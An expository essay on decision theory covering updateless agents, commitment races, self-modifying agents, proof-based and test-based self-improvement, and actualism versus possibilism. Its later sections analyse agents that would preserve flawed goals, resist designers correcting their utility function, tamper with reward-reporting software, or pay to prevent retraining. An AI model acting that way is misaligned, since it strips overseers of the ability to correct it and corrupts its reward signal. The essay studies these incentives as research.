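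Demski (2019) adds in *Troll Bridge* that an agent might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, before it finds the proof and stops. The size of the danger makes no difference. In a version where staying is worth 0, the agent would give up 10 to avoid a loss of 0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would lead to that loss. An ordinary reinforcement learner that doesn't reason about proofs can keep crossing if it initially expects crossing to be good.

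A commenter on that post thought the agent's reasoning was sane, since an agent that crosses would have to be malfunctioning. Demski replied that a chess player shouldn't reject a move on the grounds that only a mad player would make it and a mad player would then lose the game. The player has to work out where the move leads before calling it mad. This seems right, and it means that the agent has made a mistake even though its prediction is never false.

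Logical inductors may not all reason this way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted the argument and suggested considering an inductor in which one trader starts with 90% of the wealth and trades to make the agent cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to $1 as soon as the theorem prover proves a sentence, a proof that crossing is bad would ruin that trader at once. Diffractor studied the question in more detail and concluded that inductors with such jumps probably fail. The original kind can apparently fail too, because of the same unlimited riskless bets that matter in the 5-and-10 problem.

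Diffractor then limited how many shares a trader can move at once and added a rich trader that always bets on crossing. This trader loses only when the agent explores, so on average it gains from any trader that bets against it. If proofs about past crossings arrive in an unbiased order and a plausible conjecture about gambling holds, the agent is very likely to keep crossing forever, except when it explores. Diffractor calls the construction "horribly hacky" and expects a real solution to work without exploration. The construction is still good evidence that agents can reason about mathematics and cross the bridge, and that failing to cross depends on how they respond to proofs.

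### Racing to commit

Demski became more critical of updateless theories when considering how several updateless agents would interact. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) argues that an updateless agent in effect wants to move first in every game, so that others have to respond to its policy. This works well against agents that update, since they give way, but two updateless agents can't both move first. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision", because each agent has an incentive to settle its policy before it learns anything about the other's.

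The game of chicken shows how this can go wrong. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose one driver's payoffs are:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3 | 1 |
| Go straight | 4 | 0 |

Each driver can commit to going straight or wait to see whether the other has committed. A driver that waits swerves if the other has committed, and if both wait, both swerve. If a driver thinks the other will commit with probability *c*, committing is worth 4(1 − *c*) and waiting is worth 3 − 2*c*, so committing is better when *c* is below one half. If both drivers start with *c* at one quarter, each expects 3 from committing and 2.5 from waiting, so both commit and get 0.

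The drivers could correct their mistake by thinking harder about each other, but *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) explains why they might not. Working out what the other driver will do is a way of observing it. A driver who does so may discover that the other is going straight, and will then want to swerve. If the other can foresee this, it has even more reason to go straight. A driver might therefore commit after a few seconds' thought, before it learns anything that would make it want to swerve.

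Choosing a whole policy helped Dai's two numbered copies because they were the same agent with the same prior. Demski points out that separate agents have no reason to share a prior. People have roughly similar beliefs because they have learned from the same world, and an agent that sets aside what it has learned loses that similarity. Such an agent must also choose among whole policies, which is harder than choosing an action, with less time to think. Demski suspects that agents need experience of each other to coordinate, although experience can also lead them to settle on a bad arrangement.

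### Is there a general rule for what to ignore?

Soto argues that an agent can't solve this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit the dependence as before, and if it doesn't, the agent has made the decision in advance, with whatever poor beliefs it had then. An agent could avoid this dilemma if it knew every future use of a piece of information, but agents seldom do. For example, if it knew that a digit of pi would only ever help it answer one quiz question, it could commit to calculating the digit for the quiz and forgetting it afterwards.

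Soto argues informally that no rule can specify, for every prior and every environment, what an agent should let its actions depend on. This resembles the results about traps, which show that no learner can do well in every environment because some mistakes are permanent. In both cases, particular environments may be much easier. Soto accepts that most thinking may be safe in practice and that advanced agents might notice this before committing to anything rash.

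Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a properly updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self must still decide which responses should depend on which facts. Agents with different priors will decide this differently and may then come into conflict.

Another commenter would have agents update on all their calculations but on none of their observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it has no reason to join a race. It would refuse to pay when a digit of pi replaces the coin, but the commenter accepted this because such cases seem rare. It would also do badly in Agent Simulates Predictor, since it would calculate the prediction and then take both boxes. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between calculations and observations, and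 pointed out that other agents might still exploit an agent that follows this rule. Demski had leaned toward this rule in 2019, but was uncomfortable treating uncertainty about calculations so differently from uncertainty about observations.

A third suggestion was for an agent to keep improving its policy as it thinks, and always act on the best one found so far. The commenter who proposed this would also have the agent resist bullies. In the game above, suppose a driver goes straight with probability *s* when its opponent has committed to going straight. The opponent then expects 4(1 − *s*). If *s* is above one quarter, this is less than the 3 it would get if both swerved. But the resisting driver's expected payoff falls from 1 to below 0.75, and Soto asked why it would accept this once the opponent had already committed. The two drivers might also disagree about which outcome is fair.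 In addition, the agent's idea of the best policy changes as it thinks. Once it has calculated that the digit of pi is even, paying may no longer look best, unless it judges policies by what it believed before the calculation. So the agent still has to choose how early to stop updating.

In 2019, Demski suggested that agents should learn to be updateless, so that they solve the problems UDT was meant to solve without relying on a fixed prior. *In defense of open minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) develops this with an example in which a predictor returns every week to ask for another $100, always on the basis of the same digit of pi. An agent that paid the first time has the same reason to pay every time, so after 100 weeks it has spent $10,000 for the sake of a world in which that digit is different.

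Such an agent can also fail to learn what matters. Suppose that either rainbows or puppies matter, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. If rainbows matter, they are worth 100, and if puppies matter, they are worth 90. If only the actual world counts, the best policy is to look at the evidence and make whichever one matters. But if what the agent makes in the other possible world counts equally, making rainbows in both worlds is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while following the evidence is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. The agent therefore makes rainbows even when all the evidence indicates that puppies matter.

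In one of Demski's proposals, an agent at time *t* should choose using the beliefs it had at some earlier time f(t), where f(t) keeps growing. It would pay the weekly visitor for a while, then stop. Policy selection uses the same lag. Soto objected that on any single occasion the agent either uses what it knows or doesn't. Demski replied that over many occasions it can get some of the benefit of using what it knows and some of the benefit of ignoring it. Both are right, and a lag seems a sensible compromise for repeated problems, but it doesn't help with a problem that occurs only once.

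### Treating thoughts like observations

More recent proposals are meant to limit the influence of early beliefs. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) separates observations for which an agent could have planned a response from those for which it couldn't or didn't. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the agent considers the ordinary effects of its choice and also its effects on other possible worlds, which it relies on earlier versions of itself to judge. It has a limited budget for acting on these effects on other worlds. If it expects them to matter rarely, the ordinary effects will usually decide what it does.

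Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, is more sceptical. An agent that keeps to its early beliefs about mathematics "may follow a stupid strategy forever" because of one early mistake. Wyeth prefers an EDT agent that uses everything it currently knows to decide what to commit to from now on. This agent could also make foolish commitments if it were allowed to make them as soon as it started running. Wyeth suggests that a suitable prior might make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is competent, but doesn't know how to construct one.

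Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe what a good prior would have to achieve, using a mugging with evidence. A predictor tosses a biased coin, asks for $10 on heads, and may pay $100 on tails. Every bias is equally likely beforehand, and the agent sees some practice tosses. After 18 heads in 18 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 19/20. What the agent should do depends on how the predictor decides whether to pay:

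- The predictor may consider only what the agent would have done after these 18 heads. Paying is then worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent should refuse. It should pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11.
- The predictor may instead pay with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. Its willingness to pay after 18 heads then also earns money in cases where it saw something else, so it should pay regardless of the evidence.

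An updateless agent with a good prior gets both cases right without a special rule. It behaves as though it had updated on the practice tosses exactly when the predictor takes them into account. As with Dai's urn, a UDT agent chooses the same action as an updating agent whenever a choice in one situation has almost no effect on the others. Demski and colleagues would like the same to hold for thinking, so that the agent uses nearly everything it works out and ignores a result only when it has a good reason to.

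To choose a policy before it finishes reasoning, an agent needs a prior over what it might come to believe, and a logical inductor doesn't have one. At any stage, the inductor assigns probabilities to a limited number of sentences. A sentence listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any sentence in that set, so the inductor assigns it no probability. In unpublished work, Eisenstat proposed extra consistency requirements for beliefs about very long sentences. These let us treat the inductor's changes in belief as Bayesian updates, with the agent's whole state of belief as the observation. The agent must also be able to judge what would follow from a policy that responds to such states. Soto suggested requiring an agent that believes a general rule to believe its instances too, however long they are. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these requirements would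 let UDT 1.0 work for an agent that hasn't finished reasoning.

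## Agents that change their own policy

Choosing a good policy achieves little if the agent later follows a different one. Condition 5 requires the agent to carry out the policy it chose. The original derivation assumes this without argument because none of the actions in it can alter the agent. But a program that can edit its own code can alter itself, and a person can do so more crudely by starting to take a drug that changes their tastes.

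### Actions that select the next policy

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues give every action two parts. One part affects the world, and the other sets the agent's policy for the next step. The agent can stay as it is by choosing its current policy again. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead, then acts optimally according to that function.

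Learning doesn't count as self-modification here, since a learner such as a Q-learning program follows the same policy throughout.

Suppose action *a* selects the utility function u′ and the policy π′ for the next step, and *e* is the percept that follows. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to value the action:

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u′(hae) + γ · V(hae, π)]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(hae) + γ · V(hae, π)]

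Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(hae) + γ · V(hae, π′)]

Here *u* and π are the agent's present utility function and policy, γ is the weight on the future, and V is defined the same way one step later. A hedonistic agent judges each outcome by the goals it will have when that outcome occurs. The other two agents judge the whole future by their present goals, but only the realistic agent takes into account that its successor will choose the later actions.

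Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it enter a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. Suppose also that good play earns 0.5 per move, and that an agent with the new goal, which has no reason to prefer one move to another, earns 0.1 per move by the old measure. If the agent makes one last good move while entering the command, the values are:

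| Agent | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command to change its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it assumes that its present policy will choose every later move, much as the naive Ulysses assumed that he would sail home. It might enter the command by accident, or damage its own circuits without seeing any harm in it. The realistic agent foresees that its successor would play badly, so it keeps its current goal.

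### When self-modification is harmless

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by its original utility function. The proof resembles the earlier argument about partial histories. If a successor policy would do worse after some percept that could occur, choosing it would lower the value of the present action, so an optimal policy would not choose it. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as switching to code that does the same thing faster. Its successors may also contain bad instructions for situations they will never reach, just as an ex ante optimal plan may contain bad instructions for observations with probability zero.

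The earlier paper *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent will not modify itself if it does so only for a strict improvement. But Everitt and colleagues note that this also holds for ignorant agents, which never see any improvement in changing themselves. An ignorant agent is therefore safe only as long as it never modifies itself when changing and staying the same look equally good. Realistic agents can break such ties in any way.

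So a realistic agent meets condition 5 without anyone imposing it. But it also protects any faults in its original goals. Everitt and colleagues expect it to resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If the designers built it to revise that function as it learns, it will have an incentive to stop the revisions. It may also remove any exploration they added, since exploring for its own sake usually lowers expected utility. In the two-machine example with a single play, a Thompson sampler that could edit its code and judged the edit by its prior would delete the sampling. An agent that can rewrite its learning rule may therefore discard one that looks good over all environments.

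The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. The chess program would keep its goal of receiving rewards but might still alter the software that reports who won.

### Small errors and long futures

The theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent only comes close. They call it an ε-optimiser if the value of its action is within ε of the best available. At step *t*, such an agent's later policy may fall short of its original one by as much as

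min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

on average. The second term is the most that anyone could lose, because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The proof is short. A loss of δ from step *t* onward counts for γᵗ⁻¹ · δ at the start. The agent may overlook anything worth less than ε at the start, so it may accept a successor for which δ is as large as ε / γᵗ⁻¹. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45, and it reaches its maximum of 10 by step 67. If γ is 0.99, the possible loss takes over 900 steps to reach its maximum.

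The bound is an average, so things can go wrong much sooner in some situations. Suppose a first observation has probability 0.001, and a successor would earn nothing after it. With γ at 0.9, the loss would be 9 if that observation occurred, but the expected loss is only 0.009, so the agent may accept that successor.

Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong utilities, beliefs or discount rates. With the same γ, an error of 0.01 in the utility of each step causes a loss of at most 0.2, and an error of 0.01 in the probabilities of each percept causes a loss of at most about 1.65. These limits are the same at every step, because the agent refuses any change that it judges to be worse, and its judgement stays nearly correct.

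The growing losses depend on discounting. The ε-optimiser never loses more than 0.01 when judged from the start by its own standards. The large losses matter to someone who is around at step 67, or who added the discount only to make the calculations easier. For an agent with a fixed lifetime and no discounting, the same argument gives a bound of ε at every step. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying that case. They also stress that their result covers the worst case, in which an agent can make any change at any time and nobody corrects it.

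It might help if the agent knew it made mistakes and was reluctant to change itself. In this model, though, the agent's reasoning about its mistakes is prone to the same errors as the rest of its reasoning.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

Everitt and colleagues assume that percepts and utilities depend on what the agent does in the world, not on how it has modified itself. Like condition 2, this assumption rules out predictors that read the agent's policy. If the world contains such predictors, an agent may want to modify itself even if it reasons perfectly and is satisfied with its goals.

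*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate, because this causes the copy to cooperate too. If the agent misses this chance and gets another after the copying, its preferences are the same but it can no longer affect the copy's choice. CDT then recommends against the rewrite, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does.

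Like the contract in Newcomb's problem, the rewrite commits the agent in advance, but it can cover all future problems at once. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the program that a CDT agent would write to replace itself. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself at noon and will then play Newcomb's problem against two perfect predictors. The first scanned the agent at eleven and predicts from that scan what its successor will do. The second will scan the successor at one o'clock. Let *q* be the agent's probability at noon that the first predictor's opaque box is full.

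| Successor's choices | Value to the CDT agent at noon | Actual winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One box against both | $1,000,000q + $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Two against the first, one against the second | $1,000,000q + $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One against the first, two against the second | $1,000,000q + $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two against both | $1,000,000q + $2,000 | $2,000 |

For any value of *q*, the CDT agent prefers a successor that takes both boxes against the first predictor and one box against the second. Nothing the agent does at noon can affect the scan at eleven, but the scan at one will find whatever program it writes. The first predictor foresees this and leaves its box empty. The successor will always treat scans made before noon differently from those made after, and according to Arbital, so will any agents it builds.

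An EDT agent, by contrast, writes a successor that takes one box against both predictors if it regards the rewrite as evidence about what the first predictor found at eleven. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* draws the same distinction for counterfactual mugging. If the prediction came before the rewrite, a CDT agent's successor refuses to pay, while an EDT agent's successor may pay. Neither successor has a reason to pay a mugger who asked for the money before the rewrite. So both agents would replace their decision theory with something close to whole-policy choice, using the beliefs they had when they made the change.

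### Refusing an improvement

The theory an agent starts with can matter even if the agent can always switch to a better one. Soares and Fallenstein show this with an example they call retro blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if the original code indicates that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent gets an opportunity to rewrite itself so that it would never pay.

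If the original code led to this rewrite, the researcher would foresee it and leave the agent alone. But a CDT agent treats the researcher's prediction as fixed. If the researcher expects payment, the rewrite raises the agent's loss from $100 million to $150 million. If the researcher doesn't, the rewrite makes no difference. The agent therefore rejects the rewrite, and would even give up $49 million to avoid it if it were sure that the researcher expected payment. Any successor that the agent would willingly write has the same weakness.

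### Is it a virtue to recommend oneself?

Demski and colleagues regard a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another theory. CDT and EDT are inconsistent by this standard, but Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 is not. Their proof compares any policy that includes self-modification with one that produces the same outward behaviour without changing the agent's program. For example, if the first policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, the second has it pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

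This stability looks like a point in favour of choosing whole policies. The usual reply is that stability is not a mark of rationality, since agents could be rewarded for any way of thinking. If someone paid a fortune to agents that always chose the first option in alphabetical order, nearly every theory would recommend becoming such an agent, but that would hardly show that alphabetical choice is rational. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming fairness, meaning that nobody rewards or punishes an agent for how it thinks, only for what it does.

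But the result depends heavily on the assumption of fairness. Their version of fairness lets payoffs depend on everything the agent would do, including in situations that never arise. A causalist could insist on a narrower version, in which payoffs depend only on what the agent actually does. Everitt and colleagues assumed something close to this, and under their assumptions an agent that decides afresh has no reason to change itself either. Each view is therefore stable in the problems that its supporters consider fair, and we can't use stability to decide which problems those are.

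A stable agent can still be badly wrong. A realistic agent with terrible goals will keep them, and an updateless agent with a foolish prior may never see a reason to replace it. CDT supports only part of the whole-policy view, since the successor it recommends still takes both boxes when the prediction was made before the change. CDT's instability seems more troubling for someone building an agent than for someone asking which choice is rational. If the agent is likely to rewrite itself, the builder needs to know what the successor will do, and the original theory determines that only indirectly.

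### Trusting a successor whose choices one can't predict

Demski and colleagues find their theorem about UDT 1.1 unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles the whole policy in a single calculation, so there is no later self to trust. Real agents have to do new thinking as new situations arise. A useful result should therefore let an agent trust a successor without predicting its choices, which they call the Vingean principle.

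UDT 1.0 comes closer to being a theory that an agent would keep, but because it settles each choice separately, the agent can fail to coordinate with itself, as in Dai's game for two numbered copies. An agent that noticed this would want to switch to UDT 1.1, so a theorem that UDT 1.0 agents keep their theory has to assume that such problems don't arise.

According to *Tiling Without Omniscience*, the main theorem for UDT 1.0 also assumes that the agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. The paper tries to replace this assumption with learning. Under some further conditions, if the agent's errors about its own later choices shrink to zero on average, so does any advantage it sees in modifying itself.

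### Trust by proof

One could instead require an agent to prove that a change is safe before making it. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. It uses its current goals to calculate that utility, even when the rewrite would change those goals.

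Proof has a limitation, however, called the Löbian obstacle. *Working through a small tiling result* explains it with a program that may be offered chocolate, which it should accept, or shown another program's code and asked whether to accept that program as its successor. A program is defined as good if it and every later program in any chain of accepted successors would take the chocolate. A natural design accepts a successor exactly when it can prove that the successor is good.

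This program can't accept an exact copy of itself:

1. To accept the copy, it must prove that the copy is good.
2. The copy accepts any program Y that it can prove to be good, so the proof must establish that every such Y really is good.
3. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate, and so is certainly not good.
4. The proof then implies that nobody can prove Y to be good, and therefore that the system of proof never proves a falsehood.
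5. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about itself can prove anything, including falsehoods.

So if the program's proof system is reliable, the program must reject a copy of itself. It could accept a successor that used a weaker proof system, but in a chain of such successors, each would have to use a weaker system than the one before.

The post offers a partial repair, which it describes as an old idea. The repair redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only if there is a proof that the successor is good in this same sense. The program no longer has to show that all future proofs will be correct, only that a proof will exist each time, which is true by design. It can now accept its copy and the original program. But it still rejects a program that accepts successors after proving only that a proof of their goodness exists. The repair avoids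 one problem of self-reference but does not give the program general trust in its own reasoning.

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. A commenter on the post suggests requiring each successor to be very probably safe, with the risks shrinking fast enough that their total stays small. If the first successor has a 0.5% chance of going wrong and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the chain has at most a 1% chance of failing. With a risk of 0.1% per successor, a chain of 1,000 would have only a 37% chance of staying safe. The post's author replies that one would still need a reason to trust the probabilities.

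### Acceptance by test

For many years, nobody managed to build a practical Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits capable language-model agents with making something like it feasible, though by testing changes rather than proving that they are improvements. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) is a system of coding agents that edit their own code. It keeps an archive of agents, repeatedly picks some as parents, and has each produce a modified version of itself, which is then tested.

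A system that keeps an archive of its earlier versions can return to one of them if it changes itself for the worse. Without an archive, it may have no way back. The ability to recover from mistakes is also what made learning possible in Ryabko and Hutter's recoverable environments. But an archive helps only if the mistake stays inside the system, since restoring old code doesn't reverse what the new code did in the world.

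Testing also leaves more room for unexpected failures than a proof does. If a successor passes 300 independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time in situations like those tested. The trials provide much less assurance about other situations. A proof would cover every situation that meets its assumptions, but it would not show that those assumptions are true.

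Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score on coding tasks is a poor guide to how much further it can improve itself. The score is like the immediate reward from an action, while the potential for improvement is like the action's value once later choices are included. For example, an agent that scores 50 but whose descendants reach 80 is a better parent than one that scores 60 and whose descendants do no better. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), their system therefore evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants.

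In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure outside the agents decides which of them to keep and which will be parents. Because this procedure stays the same as the agents change, condition 5 still holds for the system as a whole. Some other systems relax that condition. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* says that two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, make the modification procedure itself editable. The system can then change the standard by which it accepts further changes. The Gödel machine's proof requirement was meant to keep such changes safe.

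### Could do or will do?

An agent often changes without choosing to. Its developers may retrain it, its hardware may decay, or it may lack the willpower to do later what it plans now. A whole policy can specify the best action in each of these cases, but the changed agent may not follow that policy.

Moral philosophers discuss this problem through the story of Professor Procrastinate, whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced in 1986. The professor is invited to write a review and is the best person for the job. The best thing would be to accept and write it. But if the professor accepts, the professor will never write the review, and if the professor declines, someone else will write a decent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a similar example of someone who could be charming at a former partner's wedding but would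 get drunk and ruin it.

Possibilists say that the professor should accept the request to write a review, because accepting is part of the best thing the professor could do, while actualists say that the professor should decline, because the professor wouldn't actually write it. Suppose a review by the professor is worth 10, a review by someone else 6 and no review 0. If the professor will write the review with probability *p* after accepting, then accepting is worth 10*p* and declining is worth 6, so declining is better whenever *p* is below 0.6. Ulysses reasoned in the same way when he had himself tied to the mast. *Probabilism* offers a solution for an open future, in which there may be no fact yet about what the professor would freely do. An expected-utility calculation doesn't need such a fact either, only a probability.

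Both positions have unattractive consequences. Under possibilism, the professor should accept, even though accepting will predictably lead to the worst result. Actualism seems to let people escape an obligation because of their own bad habits. Its advice can also sound contradictory, since the professor's best course over the whole month is to accept and write, but the best choice today is to decline. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, trace the debate to an argument that utilitarianism is incoherent. They also examine a third view, securitism, which counts only the options an agent can secure by what it intends now. If resolving today to write the review would get it written, the professor should accept and resolve to write it. If no resolution would last, writing the review is not among today's options.

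Securitism seems the right advice for an agent choosing a policy. The agent should compare policies only over the choices that its present decision will settle, and should predict its other choices. If it treats those other choices as options too, it makes the possibilist's mistake, as Meacham's rule did when it implied that an alcoholic should go to the bar. The agent can correct the mistake by removing those choices from its options, and can still choose the remaining part of its policy as a whole.

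The case is clearer when someone else makes the change. Suppose an agent can either start a project, worth 10 if it finishes tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't, or do something safer worth 6. If there is a 30% chance that its developers will retrain it overnight and it will then drop the project, starting has an expected value of 7. If the chance is 50%, the expected value is only 5 and the safer option is better. Even a possibilist has little reason to object to counting this risk, since the present agent could never have finished the project after being retrained.

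Gradual drift affects plans in a similar way. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of permanently losing its policy, its instruction for 69 steps from now has about an even chance of taking effect. Its instructions for distant steps therefore matter less, as though it discounted them at a constant rate. The agent still cares just as much about what happens at those steps, so it has a reason to arrange its affairs so that a changed successor couldn't easily ruin them.

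Many models of self-modification leave out the possibility that an ordinary action changes the agent. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* explains that earlier theorems treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose results are certain. A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, assumes instead that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation.

An agent that foresees a change may also try to prevent it. If the agent with the project had a 30% chance of being retrained, it would give up to 3 units of utility to prevent the retraining. Demski and colleagues use "trust" for the opposite attitude, in which the agent does not want to interfere with the people who might modify it. A realistic agent would trust them if it expected their changes to serve its present goals at least as well as it would serve them itself. It does not expect this when the developers want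 to retrain it because those goals are wrong.
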